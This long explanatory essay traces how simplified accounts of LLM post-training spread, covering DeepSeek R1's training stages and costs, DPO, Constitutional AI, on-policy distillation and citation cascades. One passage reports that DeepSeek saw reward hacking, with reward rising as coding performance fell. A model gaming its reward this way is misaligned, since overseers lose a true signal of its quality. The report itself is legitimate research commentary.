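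A program can check only some kinds of answer. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning data because their correctness is hard to determine. Its 22,000 science questions were all multiple choice, so a model could sometimes earn the reward by guessing. Microsoft AI rewrote most of its multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones for this reason. It also used an AI judge to compare some answers with the reference answer, so a "verifiable" reward can still depend on a model's judgement.

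R1-Zero was good at maths but unpleasant to read. It mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, in four stages:

1. Cold-start SFT. DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct, readable solutions to thousands of problems. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The base model then trained on these examples.
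2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. SFT on 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning examples, which DeepSeek obtained by rejection sampling from the stage 2 model. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and partly came from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data.
4. Reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general prompts, for 1,700 steps. Reward models for helpfulness and safety came in only for the last 400.

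According to the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek started both rounds of SFT from the base model. The stage 2 model therefore influenced R1 only through the examples it generated for stage 3.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold-start SFT | After reasoning RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
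| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero scored higher than the finished R1 on two of these tests, the Chinese maths competition CNMO and the science questions. The cold-start examples made the model much better at following instructions but worse at reasoning, and later stages made up some or all of that loss. The last stage, the only one with preference rewards, hardly changed the maths scores but raised the AlpacaEval score by more than 25 points. DeepSeek didn't report a version without the preference rewards, so the table can't show how much of that increase they caused.

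The preference rewards came mostly from an AI. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model by having DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order, and keeping 66,000 pairs that had a clear winner and responses of similar length. The safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, but DeepSeek doesn't specify whether people or models labelled them. R1's training therefore still included preference learning, but by the definitions used here, the helpfulness part was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) rather than RLHF. GRPO didn't cause this change, since Anthropic had already used AI judges with ordinary RLHF methods in 2022.

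DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps of preference rewards because more steps led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better responses. In one run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. For tasks without a reliable automatic check, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated SFT data and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

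### How R1 acquired R1-Zero's properties

The R1 paper makes it easy to confuse R1 with R1-Zero. Its title names R1, but its abstract credits the results to "pure reinforcement learning", which is how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The paper doesn't mention the 800,000 examples until its third section.

DeepSeek-R1's first training stage taught it to follow examples that people had selected and rewritten. Yet Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, first published as a news story in *Nature*, described DeepSeek's major innovation as using "pure reinforcement learning to create R1". The article contrasted this with teaching a model to follow human-selected reasoning examples.

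Science News was more careful at first, writing that DeepSeek trained the two models "exclusively or significantly through trial and error". But the article later described R1 as the result of adding a reinforcement learning stage to fix R1-Zero's language mixing. That leaves out both rounds of SFT and the preference rewards, and implies that R1 is a further-trained R1-Zero. DeepSeek instead trained R1 from the base model, using R1-Zero as a source of examples.

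Journalists could have found the qualification in the publisher's summary. According to the Japanese version from Nature Asia, R1's training includes an additional stage under human supervision, and R1 was shown examples of good problem-solving.

Another confusion comes from six smaller models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek released with "R1" in their names. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Someone who runs a small "R1" at home is probably using one of these models, which learned their reasoning by imitation. Imitation worked well, with the 32-billion-parameter version scoring 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a Qwen base model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

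Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, told Scientific American that "you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning". R1-Zero supports this, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's product used only reinforcement learning, or that a company would want to release a model trained that way.

### Whether reflection emerged from nothing

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of self-correction after pretraining, yet the model began to write things like "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment". Many people concluded that reinforcement learning had created reflection from scratch.

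DeepSeek's account doesn't support such a strong conclusion. DeepSeek acknowledges in the *Nature* supplement that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" in pretraining, along with many web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve. The base model could solve 15.6% of AIME problems before reinforcement learning began.

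The base model is unlikely to have copied o1 in particular, since its data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. DeepSeek also told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. But a model can learn to correct itself from older text, because people often write "wait" and "that's wrong" in forum threads and worked solutions.

To measure reflection in R1-Zero's responses, DeepSeek had three experts choose a list of words, and found that the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. The list included "wait", "mistake" and "verify", as well as "but", "however" and "check", which often have nothing to do with reflection. The responses grew much longer over the same period, so the count would have risen even if the words' share of the text had stayed the same.

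The word "wait" gives clearer evidence of a change. It was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. However, at about step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, which it credits with a sudden increase in both response length and accuracy. The higher limit may also have encouraged some of the additional reflection, but DeepSeek didn't test this.

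Kambhampati objected to treating such words as evidence of how the model solves problems. The reward depends only on the final answer, so every token in a correct response gets the same credit, including tokens from detours and dead ends. He told Science News it was "strange" to train on outcomes alone and then "delude yourself that it learned something about the process". The reflection may still be useful, since a habit that often corrects wrong answers would also earn more reward, but counting the word "wait" can't distinguish a useful habit from a harmless one.

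R1 tends to reason as "I", whereas R1-Zero more often used "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek chose R1's style for the cold-start examples because users found it more engaging. It warned that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and might lead people to trust the model more than they should. R1's human-like voice comes partly from a style that DeepSeek's annotators wrote, so it isn't proof that such a voice emerged by itself.

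### What the $6 million and the $294,000 paid for

Two figures circulate as the cost of R1, and neither covers the whole project. The smaller one comes from a table in the *Nature* supplement, which assumes that renting an Nvidia H800 GPU costs $2 an hour:

| Part of the work | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
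| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Over two thirds of the $294,000 total went on R1-Zero. The table leaves out the base model, which cost DeepSeek about $6 million, according to Scientific American. Post-training therefore made up about 5% of the combined cost of about $6.3 million.

Scientific American explained this correctly in the body of its article but wrote under the headline that DeepSeek had made the model "for $300,000". A reader who saw only that line would underestimate the cost by a factor of about 20.

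Even the $6.3 million figure leaves out some of the cost of developing R1. The table has no entry for salaries, annotators, preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, or the failed attempts at tree search and process rewards. The GPU rate is also a notional rental price, not what DeepSeek paid for its hardware. Such totals depend heavily on what a company counts. IBM's figure of $2 million for post-training the far smaller Granite 3 8B, for example, included related experiments.

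### "That recipe is dead"

Chavez makes the bluntest case for replacement in *Post-Training in 2026*, a blog post on LLM Stats. He wrote that a year earlier the standard recipe had been pretraining followed by RLHF on human preference labels, and added: "That recipe is dead." He claimed that every major model of the past year used a different set of methods, and gave R1, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex as examples. In the subtitle, he wrote that GRPO, RLVR and other methods had "replaced RLHF as the dominant post-training stack".

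The rest of the post is milder. The pipeline Chavez describes still has a stage in which the model "learns which responses humans prefer", so it includes RLHF in the loose sense of the term. One of the answers at the end begins "RLHF hasn't been fully replaced". He promised to cover techniques that "actually shipped in production models", but he recommended several, such as SimPO and ORPO (two alternatives to DPO), without naming a production model trained with them. He also gave no source for OpenAI's methods.

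The old recipe was less standard than he suggested. By early 2025, Meta had already used DPO instead of PPO for Llama 3.1, and AI2 had published a recipe with verifiable rewards. Anthropic still listed human feedback among its methods for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

The technical report on DeepSeek's next major model is the best evidence in Chavez's favour. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes RLHF as the traditional method for tasks that are hard to check, and notes that training a reward model that returns a single number takes extensive human annotation. DeepSeek no longer uses such reward models. It writes rubrics, and the model being trained also acts as the judge, reasoning about each response before scoring it. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this works better and needs "only a minimal set of diverse human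 annotations".

This departs from the InstructGPT recipe, although it retains some human input. But rubrics and an AI judge, not GRPO, replaced the human comparisons. DeepSeek could have used its judge's scores with PPO.

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 gives less support to the claim, because its training also used GRPO but still included human preferences. Microsoft AI modified GRPO to keep the model's choices from becoming too uniform or too random. It started from a model that had never seen reasoning traces and used R1-Zero's prompt for the first round, so in that respect its method was closer to R1-Zero's than R1's was. But it also trained separate specialists for science and maths, for coding and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety, and wrote that during reinforcement learning the model also learns to "follow human preference and safety signals".

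Supervised training also remained in use. Microsoft AI periodically took about a million successful responses from its reinforcement learning runs, fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on them, and resumed reinforcement learning from there. This let the team recover when a run collapsed, or move its progress to a newer base model. Mixing in responses with wrong final answers gave similar results, but the team had more than enough successful responses, so it used only those.

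### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

GRPO is also no longer the final stage of post-training at DeepSeek, which invented it. For DeepSeek-V4, the company trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as maths or coding, using SFT followed by GRPO. The pipeline for the previous model, V3.2, was similar but included a stage of mixed reinforcement learning. For V4, DeepSeek "entirely replaced" that stage with on-policy distillation, in which a single student model learns from the specialists.

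In ordinary distillation, such as DeepSeek used for the small R1 models, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. It never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because they don't appear in the teacher's text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher supplies the probabilities that it would have given to each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With N teachers, DeepSeek minimises:

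L = Σ w_i · KL( π ‖ π_i )

The sum runs over the teachers, π is the student, π_i is teacher i, and w_i is that teacher's weight. The student is meant to follow the maths specialist on maths problems and the coding specialist on programming tasks. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers.

At one point in the fruit problem, the student model must subtract either 6 or 2 from 38. If it gives each number a probability of 50%, while the maths teacher gives 90% to the correct 6 and 10% to the 2, the divergence at this token is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The divergence falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. GRPO would assign an advantage only after the final answer, and it would be the same for every token in the response. Distillation identifies which token to change, somewhat as a process reward model would, but nobody has to define or grade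 a step.

Many earlier implementations use only the token that the student wrote. In the example, the student would get a signal of +0.59 if it wrote 6 and −1.61 if it wrote 2. This signal depends on chance, which can make training unstable. DeepSeek instead compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, which has over 100,000 entries. To make this practical, it stores a compact internal state from each teacher and recomputes the probabilities when needed.

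DeepSeek writes that distillation largely avoids the performance loss that often comes from mixing different kinds of reinforcement learning or averaging the specialists' weights. The method still depends on reinforcement learning to give the teachers their skills. In V4, GRPO produces the specialist teachers and distillation combines them, so it would be inaccurate to say either that GRPO replaced RLHF or that distillation replaced GRPO.

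It is less clear whether Microsoft used the same method. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company's specialist models served as teachers for a single student model, which then went through more reinforcement learning. That could be on-policy distillation or plain imitation of the teachers' responses. The model's page in Microsoft's catalogue, *MAI Thinking 1*, mentions supervised fine-tuning on "model-generated completions", which fits imitation better. What Microsoft AI calls "self-distillation" is a separate step, fine-tuning the model on its own earlier responses.

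Researchers have quickly taken up DeepSeek's approach. *Janus-MOPD* (2026), a study of how student models learn from several teachers, cites nine other papers on multi-teacher on-policy distillation from May to October 2026. Their titles mention problems such as uneven progress across skills and deciding which teacher to trust. These papers are good evidence of interest in the method, but only a developer's own report can show that a particular model was built with it.

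## How the five accounts formed and where they differ

Each of the five accounts began with something a company or university had published, except the one about o1, which began with a leak and some hints. People dropped details as they passed the accounts on.

| Account | First source | Detail that people dropped | Who spread it | What corrected it | How long that took | How certain the correction is |
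|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF | OpenAI's announcement, January 2022 | A side note about a "slightly different" method for the API models | Researchers on LessWrong and Twitter | Janus's update, then OpenAI's model index | About ten months | Near certain about the method; open whether RLHF models wrote some of the training samples |
| DPO replaced RLHF | The DPO paper, May 2023; Ng's letter added "replaced" in January 2024 | The small size of the models tested; Ng's caution | Newsletters, tutorials and vendors | Reports on Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 and R1 | Six to twelve months after Ng's letter | Firm for models with published recipes; partial for closed labs |
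| Constitutional AI replaced human feedback | Anthropic's paper, December 2022 | The AI judged only harmlessness, and people still judged helpfulness | Journalists, tutorials and vendors | The paper itself; later, Anthropic's summaries of Claude's training | No delay for the 2022 method | Firm for the 2022 method and for several Claude models up to Opus 4.6; unknown since April 2026 |
| o1 relied on tree search and process rewards | The Q* leak, November 2023; the o1 launch, September 2024 | Authors' warnings that they were guessing | Specialist bloggers and research groups | Lambert's change of mind; DeepSeek's success without either method | Three to four months after the launch | Good for the finished model; open for its training |
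| GRPO replaced RLHF | DeepSeek's R1 paper, January 2025 | R1 also used SFT and preference rewards | Journalists and bloggers | The paper itself; the longer *Nature* version | No delay for R1's stages; eight months for the comparison with PPO | Firm for R1; unknown for most closed labs |

Developers' documents settled two of the cases. OpenAI's index names the method for text-davinci-002, and DeepSeek's paper lists R1's stages and gives scores after each one. But that paper can't show what other companies did after R1, and Anthropic still named human feedback as a training method for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. For DPO and Constitutional AI, the answer depends on the model, and it isn't public for the newest closed models. The correction about o1 is the weakest, because it relies on outsiders' reasoning, second-hand remarks and another company's results.

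An account could last for years even if it was corrected early. Anthropic explained in its 2022 paper that people still compared responses for helpfulness, but as late as 2026 writers were claiming that the company trained Claude without human feedback.

### Six recurring mistakes

The same mistakes appear in several of the accounts:

- People take a paper's method for a product's, as when readers applied the InstructGPT paper to text-davinci-002.
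- They take a published alternative for an adopted one, as when the vendor CallSphere turned three research papers into a description of what "leading labs" do.
- They take open-weight practice for closed-lab practice, as when a blog post for the ICLR conference relied on Zephyr and Tülu 2 to argue that DPO had displaced reinforcement learning.
- They take one stage for the whole pipeline, as when journalists extended Anthropic's AI feedback on harmlessness to all of Claude's training.
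- They take silence for confirmation, as Janus did when nobody who seemed likely to know objected to the claim about text-davinci-002.
- They leave an old account uncorrected, as when Singh's tutorial still rated DPO at least as highly as PPO five months after Xu and colleagues had published evidence against this.

The most common of these is confusing a paper with a product, which happens in some form in all five cases. People used OpenAI's 2023 research on step-level rewards to explain o1, and they assumed R1 was trained like R1-Zero, an experimental model. Papers are easy to explain because they have names, diagrams and equations, but someone who wants to explain how Anthropic trained its latest Claude has only the phrase "substantial post-training" to work from.

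### Citation distortion

Scientists make similar mistakes, and theirs are easier to trace because they have to cite sources. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) mapped the spread of one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that β-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Of the 766 papers he searched, 242 discussed the relevant molecules. These papers backed their statements with 675 citations, and he classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical of the claim.

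Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, reported experiments that supported the claim. Six others reported data that weakened or refuted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments. Three of the six examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, in biopsies that typically contain thousands of fibres. Two more of the six came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, so citing authors seem to have been avoiding the results rather than the researchers.

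Greenberg calls it "amplification" when support for a claim grows through papers that contain no data on it. If one review cites four experiments and ten later papers cite the review, those ten papers add 40 new citation paths to the experiments but no new evidence. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Of all paths, 95% passed through four reviews by one research group.

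Some authors also turned guesses into facts. One paper had suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that they come first. Of the 37 citations supporting this part of the claim, nine were what Greenberg calls "dead end" citations, which led to papers that did not address it. When he simulated a network in which authors also acknowledged the critical data, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

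Greenberg studied why people believed the claim, not whether it was true, and other readers might classify some of the statements differently. But the pattern isn't unique to one disease. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applies his method to 51 follow-up studies of a lung operation and describes a "frenzy of mutual citation", in which an article questioning the operation received only two citations.

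Dead-end citations are also common in writing about post-training. The three papers CallSphere cites don't show what leading labs do. Xu and colleagues claimed that Claude used PPO but cited only the chatbot's web address, and *SuperHF* credited FeedME to a paper that doesn't describe it. Ng's letter resembles one of Greenberg's reviews because it contained no new data but brought the DPO paper to many more people. Hedges also disappeared in much the same way. Ng wrote that DPO's inventors "seem to have replaced" RLHF, and by the end of the month a journal-club write-up opened by calling DPO the better method.

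Greenberg's measurements are much harder to repeat for blogs and courses. CBTW, for example, cites nothing for its claim about Claude 4, so there is no citation to count. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) provide a better model in *Scientific telephone*. They searched for a claim itself, an estimate of how much of the world lichens cover, and traced it to a 1987 publication that had not been peer reviewed. They found the claim in 76 academic articles, 13 other academic documents and 37 popular media items. Some writers gave no source, and others changed the number or its context.

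This works well for a distinctive number, and someone could trace the $294,000 cost of R1 the same way. The claim that DPO replaced RLHF is harder to trace because people word it in many ways, and a search would also find articles that dispute it. Nobody appears to have done such a count for any of the five accounts, so it is unclear how widespread each one is or which articles influenced others.

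### Academic urban legends

In *Shades of grey in academic citation practice*, Rekdal (2016) describes trying to trace a story about spinach. He had read in a 1995 journal article, itself about how false data spread through inadequate citation, that people wrongly think spinach is rich in iron because someone once misplaced a decimal point. The article cited a 1981 piece in the *British Medical Journal*, but garbled that piece's version of the story. The 1981 piece gave no source, name or date for the error, and Rekdal found no documentation that the error had ever occurred.

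Rekdal describes the shortcuts available to a writer who doesn't want to look up the older piece. Citing only the 1995 article makes it look like the original source. Citing the 1981 piece without reading it hides the shortcut. Adding several recent references makes the claim look well supported, even though they all lead back to the same sentence. Eventually some authors repeated the story as common knowledge, with no reference. Tutorials on post-training often present claims this way from the start, because their readers don't expect references.

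Rekdal observes that when several authors misreport a source in exactly the same way, they have probably copied one another. This could help trace claims that lack citations. For example, if CBTW's invented expansion of GRPO, "Guided Reward Propagation Optimization", turned up on other sites, that would suggest copying.

The spinach story also shows that a correction can be as unfounded as the myth it replaces. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), the names of the German scientists who supposedly found the decimal error vary between versions. Corrections about AI labs also need checking. Someone who learns that tree search in o1 was a guess may conclude that OpenAI rewarded only final answers, which is also a guess. A 2025 forum thread was titled *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, but other users disputed that accusation in the replies.

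### Information cascades

Janus called the text-davinci-002 episode a "misinformation cascade". The term comes from an economic theory of why sensible people copy one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as a situation in which a person does best to follow the people who acted before them and ignore their own information.

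In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to accept something equally likely to be right or wrong. Each has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way with probability p, and can see what earlier people decided but not why. The first person follows their own evidence. If the second person's evidence points the other way, the two pieces cancel out and the second person tosses a coin. If the first two both accept, the third should accept too, whatever their own evidence, because the two acceptances outweigh it. Everyone after that is in the same position, so their decisions reveal no new evidence.

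The probability that the group ends up in the correct cascade is:

p(p + 1) / ( 2(1 − p + p²) )

If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, a cascade has started after two people in 79% of cases, and it leads to the right answer only about 75% of the time. The crowd therefore does little better than one person. If people could see one another's evidence as well as their decisions, the group would almost certainly settle on the right answer eventually.

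Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, add that someone who seems slightly better informed, a "fashion leader", can start a cascade alone, so that the group's decision depends on one person's evidence. They note that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduced this risk.

The theory fits text-davinci-002 fairly well. People heard others treat the model as an RLHF model and had little way of knowing whether anyone had checked. A cascade is also fragile because everyone in it relies on little evidence, and Janus corrected the post only eleven days after publishing it. The reader of Lambert's blog who doubted their own reading of o1 after seeing his argument for hidden search behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. Unlike the people the theory describes, Lambert published his evidence,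 so others could examine it, and he changed his mind within three months.

The accounts of DPO and Constitutional AI fit the theory badly. Most people who wrote tutorials on these methods probably had no private evidence to ignore, and anyone could read the original papers. The theory also assumes that people lose something by being wrong. A tutorial writer who misdescribes Anthropic's training usually loses nothing, because the reader can't tell and the code in the tutorial still runs. This may be why these accounts have lasted longer than the theory suggests. Greenberg saw a similar problem in medicine, where claims may persist after being contradicted, even though a cascade should collapse once someone exposes it.

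### What happens to corrections

Criticism of a myth can make it look better supported. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, studied three papers critical of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them. Of 613 articles that cited these papers, 468 treated the effect as real, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it. Of the 468, 404 cited the critical paper as if it supported the effect.

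Letrud and Hernes point out that these figures may underestimate how many people the critics convinced, because someone who stops believing in the effect has little reason to mention it again. The same is true of people who stopped calling text-davinci-002 an RLHF model, so the mistaken articles still online are a poor measure of how many people still believe them.

Janus's correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, was easier to find than most because it had its own page. Forum users were still linking to it in June 2024 and February 2025. Tutorials on company websites seldom have a correction like this. The company can change the date at the top without checking the text, and a reader who finds a mistake may have nowhere to report it.

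### Secrecy, teaching, copying and changing terms

Secrecy is a good explanation for the accounts of text-davinci-002 and o1, because OpenAI had not published the facts that people needed. OpenAI's wording added to the confusion. In January 2022, it wrote that the InstructGPT models had "been in beta on the API for more than a year", so it was already using the name for more than one version. It then called them the API's default models and put the marker for the side note at the end of that sentence.

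But secrecy can't be the main cause of the other three accounts, since people could have found the missing details in the papers they were describing. It mostly helps those accounts persist, because nobody can show a doubtful reader a document that explains what OpenAI does with human preferences. Companies also benefit from a striking summary. Anthropic's "only human oversight" and DeepSeek's "pure reinforcement learning" are both true of part of the work and appear in abstracts, which many people read without the rest of the paper. There is no good evidence that either company meant to mislead anyone.

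Teachers simplify for different reasons. They have limited time and need methods that students can run. DPO suits a class exercise far better than PPO, so students may come to think of it as the normal method. Even specialists have to simplify. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) covers four years of recipes in four lines. One line distinguishes the open recipes of 2024 from closed ones with "many stages of RLHF", which the DPO slogan does not. But that line also lists Llama 3 with Tülu 3 under the sequence SFT, DPO and RLVR, although Meta's report on Llama 3 describes no RLVR stage.

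An account also spreads more easily when it makes a good story. *How click-bait was transformed into "fact" through poor academic referencing practices* (2025) opens with a remark by Rekdal that people would miss urban legends because they are fun to talk about. A university group that outdoes the big labs with a few lines of code is a better story than a method that saves memory and does slightly worse than well-tuned PPO. Likewise, an R1 that cost $300,000 is a better story than one that cost about $6 million.

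Copying happens, but it is hard to prove. De Gregorio repeated Ng's line about a standing ovation within weeks, so that link is clear. Two articles from 2026 both contrast Claude's constitution with human feedback, but each writer could have taken this directly from Anthropic's introduction. Repetition matters even when nobody copies, because people tend to believe what they have heard before. The Scholarly Kitchen quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that "familiarity is not easily distinguishable from truth."

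Terms with shifting meanings make the accounts hard to refute. "RLHF" has a narrow and a loose sense, so people can defend "DPO replaced RLHF" in one sense and repeat it in the other. "Search" also has more than one meaning, so people could agree that o1 used search without agreeing on what OpenAI had done.

More of these accounts formed because people read the sources incompletely than because labs withheld information. In three of the five cases, the first source included the missing detail, and in a fourth, the case of text-davinci-002, it included a hint. More disclosure would have prevented the speculation about o1, but probably not the claim that R1 was trained purely with reinforcement learning, which spread even though the R1 paper was unusually detailed.

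### The case for the simplified accounts

The InstructGPT pipeline is still a good introduction to reward models and PPO, even if no current product follows it exactly. A beginner would learn very little from a list of what companies haven't disclosed. The claim that DPO replaced RLHF also contained sound advice for small teams, which seldom had the resources to tune PPO.

Second-hand accounts can also spread accurate information. Scale took its description of how OpenAI's models were trained from the index, as did Fu and colleagues. Both summaries simplified the methods, but they told readers where to find the index, so readers could check the summaries against it.

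Informed outsiders were sometimes right before any lab published the facts. Janus's sources knew that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002 before Janus had seen any document ruling it out. In December 2023, Lambert wrote that leading labs train separate reward models, and in July 2024 Meta reported doing so for Llama 3, although it also used DPO. In December 2024, Lambert argued that a model could learn to check its own work from outcome rewards alone, and DeepSeek demonstrated this with R1-Zero in January 2025. Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document about its values before Anthropic had acknowledged the document.

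These people had better evidence than a typical tutorial writer. Lambert had trained models himself and talked to people at the labs, Janus had sources, and Weiss had the model's own output. Counting only their successes would still overstate their record. Lambert's first reading of o1, in September 2024, relied on hidden search. In December, on Interconnects, he answered "No" to Rush's question of whether OpenAI used MCTS during training. OpenAI had published nothing in between that settled the matter.

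## Effects on what outside researchers study

A mistaken belief about how labs train their models does more harm if it changes what outside researchers work on. That would mean researchers choose a method because they believe leading labs use it, and would otherwise have chosen a different one. Someone who uses DPO because it fits on one GPU is not an example, even if they also think OpenAI uses it.

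The o1 replication projects come closest to meeting this definition, because some teams built tree searches specifically to reproduce what they thought OpenAI had done. The evidence for DPO and GRPO is much weaker.

### Researchers' stated reasons

Some researchers name a lab's model when they explain their choice of method. *RecLLM-R1* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, describes its method as "directly inspired by" the combination of SFT and GRPO in DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek did train R1 with both, so they were following an accurate report rather than a folk narrative.

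Papers on DPO often cite Llama 3. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) mentions DPO's "rapid adoption in large-scale alignment pipelines" and gives Llama 3 as the example. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) cites Meta's Llama 3 report when it calls DPO simple and robust. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) claims that leading industry models adopted DPO "as a replacement for the more complex and resource-intensive RLHF pipeline". It names Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2 as examples, but Meta still trained a reward model in every round of Llama 3's post-training.

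These passages show that authors consider a lab's adoption of DPO a good argument for studying it. They are weaker evidence that the adoption led anyone to study DPO, since researchers can pick a method first and add a famous example when they write the paper.

*Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singlish, explicitly says that DPO's success in models like Llama 3 led to "further refinements" of the method. But the refinements it cites include one paper from 2023 and the KTO paper from February 2024, and Meta didn't release the first Llama 3 models until April 2024.

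Other researchers give reasons that have nothing to do with labs. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), researchers tuned three small, older models on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They chose DPO because Rafailov and colleagues had reported that it outperformed other methods on that dataset. They chose older models so that any safety behaviour would come from the dataset rather than earlier training.

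### What counts of papers show

*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest thing to a count of research topics before and after R1's release in January 2025. It used a language model to label 13,388 papers from Hugging Face's Daily Papers page. About 25% of the papers on reinforcement learning mentioned RLHF in mid-2024, and about 65% mentioned GRPO by early 2025. GRPO already existed in mid-2024, so R1's release probably made it popular.

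Users choose the papers on that page, which are only 2–3% of those on the preprint server arXiv, so fashionable methods may be overrepresented. The count also doesn't show whether people copied DeepSeek because it was a leading lab or tried the method because they saw good results. And because DeepSeek did use GRPO, even a clear effect would show that a technical report, rather than a mistaken belief, influenced researchers.

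Research on reinforcement learning was already growing before R1. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), the number of papers on it at major conferences rose 8.7-fold between 2017 and 2025, to about 1,202, with no clear turning point. GRPO's rise therefore looks more like a change of method within a growing field than a rush into reinforcement learning.

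Even people who wanted to reproduce R1 didn't all use its algorithm, GRPO. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication studies, notes that Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO and that Logic-RL found PPO significantly better than GRPO.

*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced a better way to measure influence. It compares how likely a phrase is to appear in a paper's abstract when the abstract of a cited paper contains that phrase with how likely it is to appear when none does. The ideas that spread most by this measure were split about equally among Big Tech, universities and mixed teams. The study is too early to cover the spread of DPO and GRPO, but researchers could apply the same measure to them.

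No published study appears to have tested whether beliefs about labs cause researchers to choose particular methods, so the effect remains an inference. Researchers could test it by sampling DPO papers from before and after Meta's July 2024 report and classifying the stated reasons for using DPO. If Meta's example influenced researchers, DPO should also have gained more users than methods that need similar compute but that no big lab had named.

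### The search for a better DPO

Researchers have proposed more than 20 variants of DPO, most of which change its loss. IPO, for example, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one:

( m − 1/(2β) )²

Here m is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the target for m is 5. The IPO loss rises once m passes 5, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling. SimPO drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token, so length alone doesn't help or hurt a response. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, and ORPO combines preference training with SFT.

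To test whether such changes help, Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, carried out about 240 training runs with shared code, data and evaluation. In 100 of them, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model using plain DPO and 19 alternatives, with five random seeds for each. The training and test problems came from GSM8K, a grade-school maths dataset.

None of the alternatives was significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%, but its p-value of 0.013 was above Li's threshold of 0.0026. Li set a stricter threshold than the usual 5% because, at that level, about one of the 19 comparisons would pass by chance. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse, at 38.2%.

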